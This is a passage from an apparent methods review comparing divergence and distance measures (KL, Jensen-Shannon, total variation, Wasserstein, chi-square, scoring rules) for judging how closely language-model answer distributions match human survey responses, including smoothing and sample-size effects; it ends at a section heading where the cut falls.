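Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, defend forward KL for training and testing classifiers on labels about which people disagree. They call it mode-covering, because a model can't score well while ignoring a label that many annotators chose, and they call reverse KL mode-seeking. They overstate the contrast when they write that, for human shares of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), reverse KL is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the first label. Its value there is 0.74 bits, but it is zero when the model matches people exactly, which by Gibbs' inequality is the minimum for both directions. The best model can differ between the two directions only when no available model matches people exactly, as in the example of the divided public.

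Kural, Gebeşçe and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Divergence for Human-AI Collaboration and Cognitive Trust*, used KL divergence in both directions to study how similar people's decisions are to a model's. Their 100 participants read 50 pairs of sentences and considered whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, they saw the percentages that five systems gave to these three labels and picked the set closest to their own view. The researchers matched each participant to the most similar system using Jensen-Shannon distance, a symmetric measure related to KL divergence. Participants then rated how willing they would be to collaborate with that system and how much they trusted it to make rational decisions.

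| Matched system | Participants | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Collaboration (out of 5) | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60 | 0.53 | 1.21 | 3.9 | 3.36 |
| LSTM | 34 | 0.64 | 1.20 | 3.7 | 3.41 |
| Davinci | 6 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 4.1 | 2.66 |

Davinci, a GPT-3 model from OpenAI, had the lowest reverse KL and the highest collaboration rating. Kural and colleagues suggest that people like working with a system that shares their confidence. Davinci also had the highest forward KL and the lowest trust rating, which the researchers attribute to its overconfidence on questions where the participants were unsure.

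The data give this explanation little support. Only six people were in the Davinci group, and Davinci's lower accuracy could by itself explain their low trust, since it answered 42% of the questions correctly, compared with 72% for each of the other two systems. Between those two, the LSTM had higher forward KL but also slightly higher trust. The study is better evidence that the two directions of KL can rank systems differently, because Davinci was the closest to its users in one direction and the furthest in the other.

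KL divergence depends on direction, but the sign of the difference between the two directions does not show which distribution is broader. Osaki (2026), in *A Note on the Kullback–Leibler Divergence in Discretized Empirical Distributions*, gives an example with two distributions over ten categories. They contain the same shares in a different order, so they are equally broad by any entropy measure, yet their KL divergence is 0.603 nats in one direction and 0.403 in the other.

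Osaki also compared the topics of 47,570 COVID-19 preprints across six groups (15 pairs). The difference between the two directions of KL divergence had a rank correlation of at most 0.35 with differences in breadth. Its correlation was 0.81 with a measure of how much probability each group placed on topics nearly absent from the other. Both quantities come from the same distributions, so this describes what drives the difference but is not an independent test. Still, it suggests checking for nearly absent options before interpreting the direction.

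### When a probability is zero

Forward KL is infinite if people sometimes give an answer to which the model assigns zero probability. For the two groups with 2 bits of entropy, the KL divergence is 0.5 bits when the answers come from the group with four equal options. It is infinite when they come from the other group, because a code built for four options has no codeword for the fifth.

The original library example has the same problem. The model never disagreed in 100 runs, but 15% of people did, so forward KL is infinite while reverse KL is 0.87 bits. If a researcher averages forward KL over hundreds of questions, one infinite value makes the average infinite.

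d'Eon and colleagues make this their main complaint against KL divergence. In one of their examples, 1 of 100 people chooses the first of three actions, 19 choose the second and 80 choose the third. One model predicts (0, 1, 0) and another predicts (0, 0.2, 0.8). The second is almost exactly right and the first is badly wrong, but both have an infinite KL divergence. Both also rank below any model that gives every action some probability, however poor its predictions are otherwise. This matters in game theory, where classical theories often predict that people will never choose certain actions.

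The usual remedy is smoothing, which replaces zeros with small positive numbers, but the result depends on how small those numbers are. Suppose a model matches the skewed library answers closely, with shares of (0.42, 0.32, 0.16, 0.10, 0). Its only zero is for "strongly disagree", which 5% of people chose.

| Replacement for the zero | Contribution of "strongly disagree" (bits) | Forward KL of the model (bits) |
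|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 0.000001 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 0.0000000001 | 1.44 | 1.37 |

A model that picks options at random has a forward KL of 0.31 bits. The close match beats this with a replacement of 0.001 but loses with either of the smaller numbers. The people's and models' answers are the same in each case, so the researcher's choice of constant determines the ranking.

Papers add constants of very different sizes to the probabilities. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), a comparison of models' stated and revealed preferences, adds 0.001 to the probabilities in the denominator. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge* adds 0.00000001 to every probability in both distributions and rescales them. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, chose Jensen-Shannon divergence partly because it is bounded, but when numerical errors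 still produced infinities, they added 0.0000000001 and rescaled.

Units add to the confusion. *Alignment Revisited* works through an example with base-10 logarithms and gets 0.1111, which is about 0.37 bits.

Some methods base the replacement on the data. *An audio-to-analysis pipeline with certified transcription for information-theoretic profiling* (2026), a study of piano music, adds 0.5 to the count of every category before computing shares. For the close match above, this gives a forward KL of 0.10 bits if the zero comes from 100 runs, 0.26 bits for 1,000 runs and 0.43 bits for 10,000. It makes sense for the penalty to grow with the number of runs, because never seeing an answer in 10,000 runs is much stronger evidence that the model rarely or never gives it than never seeing it in 100.

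Adding 0.5 to each count works badly when there are many options and few answers. With 300 airports and 100 runs, it would add 150 imaginary answers to the 100 real ones. Osaki instead mixes each distribution with a small share of the even split, 0.1% in his main analysis. With 500 categories, an otherwise empty category then gets a probability of 0.000002. He also repeats the analysis with other amounts of smoothing, which would have exposed the reversal in the library example too.

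An infinite value is a fair score when a theory predicts that nobody will choose an action, because a single person who chooses it refutes the theory. But a zero from 100 runs of a model is only an estimate of the probability, so an infinite score may be unwarranted. Reading token probabilities avoids exact zeros, because a language model gives every token at least some probability. When a model generates percentages as text, a zero may be a small number rounded down.

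Smoothing also doesn't remove the sensitivity to rare answers. In another of Osaki's examples, the first distribution gives one category a probability of 0.000001 and the second gives it 0.25. The first distribution is more spread out and gives each of the other nine categories more probability than the second does. The KL divergence is 0.351 nats averaged over the first distribution and 2.934 nats averaged over the second. That one category contributes about 3.1 nats to the larger value, and the other nine together reduce it slightly.

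### Why do researchers still use it?

Researchers still regularly use KL divergence. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) uses it to compare language models and specialised decision models with people in seven economic games. The decision models were closer to people in all 40 comparisons. For example, their KL divergence was 3.12 to 3.47 bits lower than that of the language model Gemma.

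*A neural network walks into a lab* (2020) gives a statistical argument for KL divergence: minimising it between data and a model is equivalent to maximising the model's log-likelihood, the standard way to fit a statistical model. The model with the lowest forward KL is therefore the one that makes the observed human answers most probable. d'Eon and colleagues reply that the textbook case for likelihood assumes that one of the candidate models is true. Simple models of behaviour are nearly always approximations, and likelihood may then rank two wrong models in an order that few people would defend.

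A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. As d'Eon and colleagues recount, the logarithmic score behind cross-entropy is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to the answer that occurred. This is an advantage for unordered options, but on an ordered scale it means KL divergence does not distinguish near misses from distant ones.

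KL divergence also has Shannon's third property, that the value for a choice can be built up from successive choices. Arthur Hobson proved that KL divergence is the only measure of difference that meets a list of requirements extending Shannon's. In the mirror-image example, 1.10 of the 1.37 bits come from the split between the agreeing side and everyone else. The remaining 0.26 bits come from differences within those two groups (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding). A researcher can therefore see how much of a mismatch is about taking sides and how much is about strength of opinion, which the total alone doesn't show.

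Other researchers prefer a measure that is symmetric and has an upper limit. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (2020) chose Jensen-Shannon distance as its main measure for this reason and kept KL divergence as a complement. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) uses distances that stay finite when people and models give different sets of answers. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition on predicting how annotators disagree, dropped the cross-entropy of its earlier editions after other researchers found it behaved counterintuitively. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), however, recommends either KL divergence or Wasserstein distance to catch models that reproduce only the average human answer.

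KL divergence can also favour a model that was trained on human distributions by minimising the same measure. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) notes that its KL measure is identical to the loss used to train one of its models. The test questions were new, so the comparison was not circular, but the measure still favoured that model's objective. The study therefore also reports a squared-error score and the correlation between human and model entropy, which none of its models had been trained to optimise.

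d'Eon and colleagues recommend squared error as well, computed by squaring the difference in each share and adding up the results. On the library question, the close match scores 0.0034 and random answers score 0.085, so the close match wins clearly and nobody has to choose a constant. However, squared error treats a drop from 5% to 0% exactly like a drop from 40% to 35%. KL divergence depends on ratios, so it treats the first as far more serious. If the 5% are a minority whose views a survey needs to capture, that sensitivity is a reason to use KL divergence. If they are people who clicked the wrong box, it is a reason to avoid it.

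## Which divergence suits categories, rating scales, numbers and free text?

KL divergence can be infinite, depends on which distribution comes first, and ignores the order of the options. Other measures avoid some of these problems, and which problems matter depends on the form of the answers. Political parties have no inherent order, levels of agreement with a statement do, and commuting times have both an order and a unit. Free-text replies have no categories until someone creates them.

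### Unordered categories

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

TV(P,Q) = ½ Σ |p − q|

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. It equals the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. Meister and colleagues used it to compare stated percentages with token probabilities. It is also the largest difference between the shares that the two distributions give to any set of answers. For the skewed library answers and their mirror image, it is 0.55, because 70% of one and 15% of the other are on the agreeing side.

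Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint M, which gives each option the average of its two shares:

JS(P,Q) = ½ D(P||M) + ½ D(Q||M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays the same when P and Q are swapped. It is always finite, because the midpoint M gives some probability to every option that either distribution uses, and with base-2 logarithms it is at most 1 bit. It equals the entropy of M minus the average entropy of P and Q. For the two groups with 2 bits of entropy each, the midpoint has 2.14 bits, so their divergence is 0.14 bits.

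Suppose someone flips a coin to decide whether to show you a person's answer or a model's, without telling you which. Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average number of bits of information you get about the source from seeing the answer. If you guess as well as possible, you will identify the source correctly (1 + TV)/2 of the time, where TV is the total variation distance. For the skewed answers and their mirror image, that is 77.5%.

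| Comparison | KL in each direction (bits) | Jensen-Shannon (bits) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed answers and mirror image | 1.37, 1.37 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| The two groups with 2 bits of entropy | 0.50, infinite | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| People and the close match | infinite, 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| People and random answers | 0.31, 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Under forward KL, the rank of the close match (the model that never strongly disagreed) depended on the constant that replaced its zero for "strongly disagree". Jensen-Shannon divergence and total variation need no such constant, and both ranked the model well ahead of random answers.

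A drawback of both Jensen-Shannon divergence and total variation is that they give little weight to missing answers. If 1% of people hold a view that the model never expresses, that option adds only 0.005 to either measure. Jensen-Shannon divergence still counts a drop from 5% to 0% about 20 times as much as a drop from 40% to 35%, while total variation and squared error count the two drops equally.

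Researchers often report the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.37 for the two groups with 2 bits of entropy. The abbreviation JSD can mean either. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) uses it for the distance, and *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the divergence. A reader who mistakes the distance for the divergence could think that a model is much further from people than it is.

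### A survey where the measure changed the verdict

Giarimpampa and colleagues asked six models to reproduce the published answers of 20 practitioners from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. Each model simulated the whole group ten times. The models looked close to the practitioners under Jensen-Shannon divergence, but most had large mismatches under Pearson's chi-square divergence, and the models' ranking changed markedly.

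Chi-square divergence squares the difference between the model's share m and the human share h, then divides by the human share:

χ² = Σ (m − h)² / h

The chi-square divergence divides each squared difference by the human share, so errors on rare options count heavily. Suppose people's answers are split (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) over three options and a model's are split (0.55, 0.34, 0.11). The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.04 bits, and the chi-square divergence is 1.01, of which 1.00 comes from the option that 1% of people chose. The study converts the measures into scores using 1 − JS and 1/(1 + χ²), which would give this model 0.96 and 0.50.

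These two scores are on different scales, so the gap between them exaggerates the disagreement. The change in ranking is more informative. Giarimpampa and colleagues explain that the models tend to give too much probability to options that practitioners rarely chose, which is a real fault in a simulated expert. But with 20 respondents, one person is 5% of the sample, so the shares of rare options are the least certain, and chi-square relies on them most. Chi-square is also infinite if a model uses an option that no practitioner chose. I would not rank models on chi-square alone with so small a sample.

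Jensen-Shannon divergence doesn't always make models look close to humans. The same study used it to compare models with annual practitioner surveys from 2017 to 2025 and found weak alignment in every year.

Two measures can also disagree because of how researchers average them. The Hellinger distance, √(1 − Σ √(pq)), runs from 0 to 1 and, like Jensen-Shannon divergence, stays finite when a share is zero. Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, used both to compare models with public opinion in 12 Asian countries and territories. When they prompted Gemma-3-12B in Sinhala instead of English, its average Jensen-Shannon divergence from Sri Lankan opinion fell from 0.47 to 0.32, but its average Hellinger distance fell only from 0.49 to 0.47. They conclude that local languages improve the overlap between distributions but don't correct more fundamental shifts in probability.

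Averaging is another possible explanation. On any single question, Jensen-Shannon divergence in bits lies between the squared Hellinger distance and 1.44 times that square, so the two measures can't disagree much until they are averaged across questions. Suppose the Hellinger distance falls from 0.9 to 0.5 on one question and rises from 0.1 to 0.5 on another. Its average stays at 0.5, but the average of its square falls from 0.41 to 0.25. Sinhala prompts may therefore have helped mostly on the questions where the model's answers had been furthest from people's.

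### Does a small distance guarantee similar entropy?

For a fixed number of options, two distributions with a small total variation distance must have similar entropies. If the distance is δ and there are K options, the entropy gap in either direction is at most

δ log₂(K − 1) + h(δ)

where h(δ) is the entropy of a yes/no question with shares δ and 1 − δ. (The formula holds for δ up to 1 − 1/K, beyond which the limit is simply log₂ K.) The gap reaches this maximum when people are unanimous and the model spreads a share δ of its answers evenly over the other options.

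| Total variation distance | Largest entropy gap, 5 options (bits) | Largest entropy gap, 300 options (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.67 | 1.29 |

The guarantee is weaker for long lists, because a small share of answers can add a lot of entropy if those answers are spread over hundreds of airports.

A small KL divergence gives the same kind of guarantee, because total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence in nats. For example, a KL divergence of 0.01 bits limits total variation to about 0.06.

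Two distributions can have the same entropy and still differ. For example, the skewed answers and their mirror image have an entropy gap of zero but a total variation distance of 0.55.

### Ordered scales

KL divergence, total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence all ignore the order of the options, so on a rating scale they count a miss of one point as heavily as a miss of several points.

Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, uses the order. It compares cumulative shares, the running totals from one end of the scale to the other:

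W(P,Q) = Σ |F_k − G_k|

Here F_k and G_k are the shares of P and Q that fall on the first k options, and the sum runs over the boundaries between neighbouring options. Each term is the share of answers that must cross one boundary to turn P into Q. The sum is the average number of steps an answer has to move.

| Boundary after | Skewed | Mirror image | Difference | Two-peaked | Single-peaked | Difference |
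|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Agree | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Disagree | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| **Wasserstein distance** | | | **1.80** | | | **0.90** |

Both pairs have a total variation distance of 0.55, and their Jensen-Shannon divergences are 0.30 and 0.29 bits. But their Wasserstein distances differ by a factor of two, because turning the skewed answers into their mirror image moves many of them from one end of the scale to the other, while turning two peaks into one mostly moves answers from the ends to the middle.

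The largest possible Wasserstein distance (W) on a scale with N options is N − 1 steps, so researchers often report 1 − W/(N − 1) as an alignment score. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) trace this score to Santurkar and colleagues' work on US opinion surveys and describe it as the standard metric in the field. They prefer Wasserstein distance to KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence because a shift from "strongly agree" to "agree" should count as a smaller difference than a shift to "strongly disagree". They use the World Values Survey to compare three models with 63 demographic groups from the US, Poland and China. The Chinese model Qwen3-4B had the worst result, with an average distance of 0.436 of the maximum on the Chinese groups. On a ten-point scale, this is equivalent to moving answers by an average of almost four points.

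High alignment scores can be easy to get. On the library question, a model that always says "agree" and a model that answers at random both have a Wasserstein distance of 0.90 from people. Both get an alignment score of 0.775, although the first has zero entropy and the second has the maximum.

Scores also depend on the number of options. Moving 20% of the answers changes the score by 0.20 on a yes/no question, but moving 20% by one step on a five-point scale changes it by only 0.05. Shankar and colleagues found that GPT-4o-Mini's alignment score was 95.2% on questions that weren't about religion and 90.2% on those that were, although its Jensen-Shannon divergence was almost the same on both. The model may have made larger errors along the scale on the religious questions, or those questions may have had fewer options.

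### Are the steps on a scale equal?

The main objection to Wasserstein distance is that it requires distances between the options, while a survey scale gives only their order. "Agree" lies between "strongly agree" and "neither", but not necessarily halfway. Counting each step as 1 assumes that the options are equally spaced.

One reply is that ignoring the order of the options also assumes something about distance. Total variation is the Wasserstein distance when every two different options are 1 apart. For an agreement scale, equal steps between neighbouring options are surely closer to the truth than equal distances between all options.

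Researchers can also vary the spacing by multiplying each boundary's difference by the width of that step. The skewed pair has a larger difference than the peaked pair at all four boundaries, so it is further apart whatever the widths. The tie between random answers and constant "agree" does depend on the widths. Doubling the step between "strongly agree" and "agree" makes the random model closer to people (1.10 against 1.30), while doubling both steps on the disagreeing side makes the constant model closer by the same figures. Because the ranking changes with the chosen widths, it is not a finding about the models.

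The objection is strongest when the options have no real order. Santurkar and colleagues compiled OpinionQA from US survey questions and treated all its answer sets as ordered. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, judge that only about 40% of them truly are. One question asks whether men or women in high office are better at being honest, and lists "men are better", "women are better" and "no difference". In that order, "men are better" is closer to "women are better" than to "no difference". "Refused", another option in these surveys, has no place on any scale.

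Merzlyakova and colleagues report Wasserstein distance, Jensen-Shannon distance and the average of the two. The separate figures are more useful than the average, which can't show whether a model picked the wrong categories or was off by one step on the scale. Elle instead assigns one measure to each kind of question. Elle studies reward models, which score responses during the training of language models, and converts their scores into response distributions. The study uses Wasserstein distance for 493 ordered OpinionQA questions, with refusals removed, and Jensen-Shannon distance for unordered responses from another dataset. Elle reports choosing these measures for their popularity and says total variation would also have been sensible.

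*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, the competition that dropped cross-entropy, similarly used Manhattan distance for categories and Wasserstein distance for ratings. Manhattan distance is the sum of the absolute differences, or twice the total variation distance. The organisers found both measures intuitive and robust in practice, but they note that the maximum Wasserstein distance depends on the scale. The lowest distance was 0.746 for sarcasm, which people rated from 1 to 6, and 0.983 for whether two questions meant the same, which they rated from −5 to 5. Dividing each distance by the maximum for its scale gives 0.15 for sarcasm and 0.10 for the question pairs, which reverses their order.

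### Numerical answers

Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence perform worse on finer scales. In one of the competition's examples, four people rated how similar two questions about aliens were and gave −3, −1, 4 and 5. A model that predicted −2, 0, 3 and 3 would be close to every rating but match none of them. Its total variation distance from the people's ratings would be 1, the same as for a model that always predicted −5. The Wasserstein distance would be 1.25 points for the first model and 6.25 points for the second.

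With numbers such as commuting times, exact matches are even rarer. The usual remedy is binning, or sorting the numbers into intervals and treating each interval as a category. But the choice of intervals can determine the result. Suppose four people commute for 18, 28, 38 and 48 minutes and a model gives 21, 31, 41 and 51. If the intervals are ten minutes wide and start at 15, the two distributions are identical and the divergence is zero, but if they start at 10, the distributions differ.

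| Bins | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| 1 minute wide | 1 |
| 10 minutes wide, starting at 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 minutes wide, starting at 5 | 0 |

Forward KL is infinite with either of the first two sets of bins and zero with the third. Narrow bins turn small errors into complete mismatches, and wide bins can hide real differences.

Wasserstein distance needs no bins. If people and the model gave the same number of answers, a researcher sorts both lists from lowest to highest, pairs the answers in order, and averages the absolute differences. Here the result is 3 minutes, which is easy to interpret. If the lists differ in length, the distance is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves.

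A distance in minutes can't be averaged with one in dollars unless the researcher rescales both. Extreme values also strongly affect the distance. If one of a model's 100 answers is 600 minutes instead of 50, the distance can rise by as much as 5.5 minutes.

Weather forecasters use a related measure, the continuous ranked probability score, which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe as the most popular score for numerical forecasts in meteorology. It compares a predicted distribution with a single observed answer y:

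CRPS = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from the prediction. The first term penalises predictions far from the answer. The second gives credit for spread, so that a forecaster who is unsure doesn't gain by pretending otherwise. A researcher can estimate both terms from a model's sampled answers without creating bins.

### Each scoring rule has its own entropy

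The continuous ranked probability score is a proper scoring rule, like the logarithmic score behind cross-entropy. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) explains that every such rule has a matching entropy and divergence. If the score is a penalty, the entropy is the average penalty for reporting the true distribution, and the divergence is the extra penalty for reporting a different one. For the logarithmic score, these are Shannon entropy and KL divergence.

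| Scoring rule | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Σ p log₂(1/p) | Σ p log₂(p/q) |
| Quadratic (Brier) | 1 − Σ p² | Σ (p − q)² |
| Ranked probability, equal steps | Σ F(1 − F) | Σ (F − G)² |

The quadratic entropy is the probability that two randomly chosen answers differ, and its divergence is the squared error that d'Eon and colleagues recommend. The ranked probability entropy is half the average distance between two randomly chosen answers, so it takes order into account. It is 0.95 for the two-peaked library answers and 0.54 for the single-peaked ones, although their Shannon entropy is the same. It is 0.625 for both the skewed answers and their mirror image, which also have the same diversity under the similarity-based measure.

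These divergences can rank two imperfect models differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel stress that this can happen even with unlimited data. The researcher therefore has to decide which errors matter for their purpose.

Neither total variation nor Hellinger distance is the matching divergence of a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery cite a result by Robert Nau which implies that, for continuous distributions, no proper scoring rule ranks forecasts in the same order as either distance. This matters when only a few people answer each question.

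The irony dataset in the 2025 competition had about five annotators per item. Suppose 90% of people would call a certain reply ironic. All five annotators will do so 59% of the time, so the prediction with the lowest expected Manhattan distance is 100%, not 90%. A model therefore scores better if it ignores the minority. Squared error has its lowest expected value at the true 90%, however few annotators there are. With 100 annotators per item, as in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, the best prediction under Manhattan distance is also 90%.

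### Free text

If 100 people and 100 model runs all word their answers differently, each set has an entropy of 6.64 bits and the total variation distance between them is 1. These figures would be the same even if the answers agreed in substance, so the researcher has to group the answers first or measure how similar they are.

Grouping responses can hide differences but can't create them. Suppose half of the people want a library to buy more novels and half want more children's books, while a model always asks for novels. The total variation distance is 0.5 if these are separate categories and 0 if both count as "books". *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) points out that differences within groups never contribute a negative amount to KL divergence, so the divergence between groups is a lower limit on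 the divergence between the ungrouped responses.

Their experiment compared 5,000 human texts with 5,000 from each of eight GPT-2 systems, which are much weaker than today's models, and it concerned the quality of text rather than opinions. One method estimated the probability of the exact wording. The other turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts near each other, and sorted the embeddings into 500 clusters. Every divergence they tried agreed better with human judgements of quality when they computed it from clusters, and the grouping mattered more than the choice of divergence.

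The clusters also missed some differences between texts. Removing every "a", "an" and "the" from human texts hardly changed the divergences, and the cluster-based measures rated these altered texts as closer to normal human writing than GPT-2's output. Ignoring grammar could be an advantage in opinion research, but clusters can ignore content as well. Clusters built from general web text predicted whether a review was positive or negative, but clusters predicted a text's topic reasonably well only when the researchers built them from texts that differed in topic. A researcher who reuses clusters built from other texts therefore can't assume that they separate the opinions of interest.

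Language models can now sort free-text answers into the original survey options. Merzlyakova and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to sort answers from three smaller models, and checked random samples by hand. For two of the three models, the Jensen-Shannon distance from people's answers was similar whether the model picked an option or wrote freely, which suggests that the sorting did not cause most of the mismatch. However, the sorting model put answers that fitted no option into "Refused", together with real refusals, so a model that gave a thoughtful answer outside the survey's categories would look evasive.

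The same study shows that converting answers into a distribution can matter as much as sorting them. In another format, the models rated their agreement with a separate statement for each option, and the researchers averaged the ratings and rescaled them to sum to 1. Mistral-7B, the closest model to people in the other two formats, was now the furthest away. Distances also fell overall, which Merzlyakova and colleagues attribute partly to the conversion. For example, average ratings of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 become (0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20) after rescaling. This is close to an even split, even if the model would always pick the first option when it had to choose.

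Researchers can also compare free-text answers without grouping them. The energy score, which Gneiting and Raftery present as a generalisation of the continuous ranked probability score, needs only the distances between answers, which can be computed from embeddings. The result then depends on the researcher's choice of embedding instead of the choice of categories. If an embedding places "open the library on Sundays" next to "don't open the library on Sundays" because they share most of their words, the score will treat opposite opinions as a near match.

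## How large must a divergence be before it means something?

Researchers rarely know a population's true response distribution. They have answers from a sample of people, and often only a sample of the model's answers too. Two samples from the same distribution almost never match exactly, so the estimated divergence between them is almost always above zero. Entropy estimates from small samples, by contrast, are too low on average.

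Both errors appear when a researcher asks two people from an evenly split population a yes/no question. The population's true entropy is 1 bit. Half the time the two people disagree, and the sample matches the population. The other half of the time they agree, so the estimated entropy is 0 and the KL divergence of the sample from the population is 1 bit. On average, the entropy estimate is 0.5 bits too low and the divergence estimate is 0.5 bits too high.

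The two errors are the same size for any sample. The KL divergence of a sample from the true distribution is its cross-entropy minus its entropy. A sample's shares are right on average, so its cross-entropy averages out at the true entropy. Whatever the estimated entropy lacks on average therefore turns up as divergence. With K options and n answers, both errors are about

(K − 1) / (2n) nats.

*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives this figure for entropy. For KL divergence, the figure follows from a result in *Chernoff-type Concentration of Empirical Probabilities in Relative Entropy* (2020) that n times the divergence approaches a gamma distribution with mean (K − 1)/2 as the sample grows.

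### Thirty people and five options

For 30 people and five options, the formula gives 4/60 = 0.067 nats, or 0.10 bits. Suppose a model's token probabilities for the library question equal the population's true shares, (0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05). The expected counts among 30 people are 12, 9, 4.5, 3 and 1.5. If the actual counts are 12, 6, 5, 3 and 4, the forward KL is 0.10 bits, even though the model matches the population exactly.

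To judge a particular divergence, a researcher also needs to know how much it varies by chance. Multiplying the KL divergence in nats by 2n gives the likelihood-ratio statistic. If people's answers come from the model's distribution, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, as *Sharp Concentration Inequalities for the Centered Relative Entropy* (2021) recounts. With five options, it exceeds 9.49 by chance only 5% of the time. For 30 answers, 2n is 60, so the threshold is 9.49/60, which is 0.158 nats or 0.23 bits. The sample above has a statistic of 4.0, and a value at least that large occurs by chance about 40% of the time.

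| People | Average KL from chance (bits) | 5% threshold for KL (bits) | Average total variation from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.096 | 0.228 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.029 | 0.068 | 0.07 |
| 500 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

The last column, for the library shares, falls more slowly than the others, so halving the total variation that chance produces takes four times as many people.

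Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the bias. With 30 people answering each of 500 five-option questions, a perfect model would have an average KL divergence very close to 0.10 bits, and the average would look precise because so many questions went into it.

Sampling the model as well adds more noise. With 30 people and 100 model runs, the average KL divergence due to chance alone rises to about 0.125 bits, provided that no option is missing from the model's runs. Sampling also makes the human entropy 0.096 bits too low and the model's 0.029 bits too low. These errors only partly cancel in the entropy gap, so the gap is 0.067 bits too high and the model looks more varied relative to people than it is.

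### Correcting entropy, and when the formulas fail

The Miller–Madow correction adds the expected shortfall, (K − 1)/(2n) nats, back to the estimated entropy. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) used it in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* when comparing eight models with groups of US survey respondents, some with only 20 members. For a group of 20 and a four-option question, the correction adds 0.11 bits. The models' answers still had 0.26 to 0.33 bits more entropy than people's after the correction, so the small group sizes did not cause that difference.

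The correction can be large for models too. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measures whether a model's entropy falls at every step of its reasoning, using only five sampled answers per step. If all five differ, the correction is 0.4 nats, or 0.58 bits. It mostly cancels when neighbouring steps are compared, and the study found that it would not have changed any classification of whether entropy fell at every step.

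These formulas need plenty of answers per option. A common rule of thumb is an expected count of at least five for each option. With 30 people, the library question falls short of this for three of its five options, though the average of 0.10 bits is still accurate. The formulas can be far off when the list of options is long. If 100 travellers choose at random among 300 equally likely airports, the formula gives an entropy shortfall of 2.16 bits, while the true figure is 1.89. The error is worse when answers are concentrated. When Llama-3.3-70B named O'Hare in all 300 of its single answers, the entropy was 0, and a correction based on 300 options would raise it to 0.72 bits.

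*Entropy trajectory shape* counts only the options that appeared, which would leave the O'Hare figure at 0. But that corrects too little when some rare options haven't appeared yet. According to *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014), the uncorrected estimate is reliable only when there are many more answers than options. If the number of answers grows only in proportion to the number of options, the worst-case error never disappears, even with the Miller–Madow correction.

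The chi-squared threshold is also approximate. *Finite-Sample Concentration of the Multinomial in Relative Entropy* (2019) proves a limit that holds for any sample size, but it is cautious. For 30 people and five options, it implies a threshold of 0.53 bits, more than twice the approximate one. It is usually better to find the threshold by simulation, drawing 30 answers from the model's distribution thousands of times, computing the divergence each time, and taking the value that only 5% of these divergences exceed.

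*ChronoCulture* (2026), which tests whether models know how cultural attitudes have changed over time, estimates how much survey results can differ through sampling alone. For each pair of survey years, the researchers assumed that opinion had not changed, drew two samples of 500 people from the older distribution and measured the distance between them. They repeated this 200 times. The median distance was 0.016, and for a typical pair, 5% of the distances exceeded 0.034. Sampling alone can therefore produce differences of about 0.03, the benchmark's cutoff for calling opinion stable.

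A fixed tolerance is simpler but can be too small to rule out chance. Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked a model to name the best music album 50 times under each of many conditions, and disregarded changes of up to 6 percentage points in the leading album's share. If the true share is 88%, two samples of 50 will differ by more than that over a quarter of the time. When the prompt described the user as female, the share rose from 88% to 96% at one temperature, which could easily be chance. But it also rose at the other two temperatures, from 90% to 100% and from 82% to 98%, and chance is unlikely to explain all three increases.

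### Replacing the distance with a test

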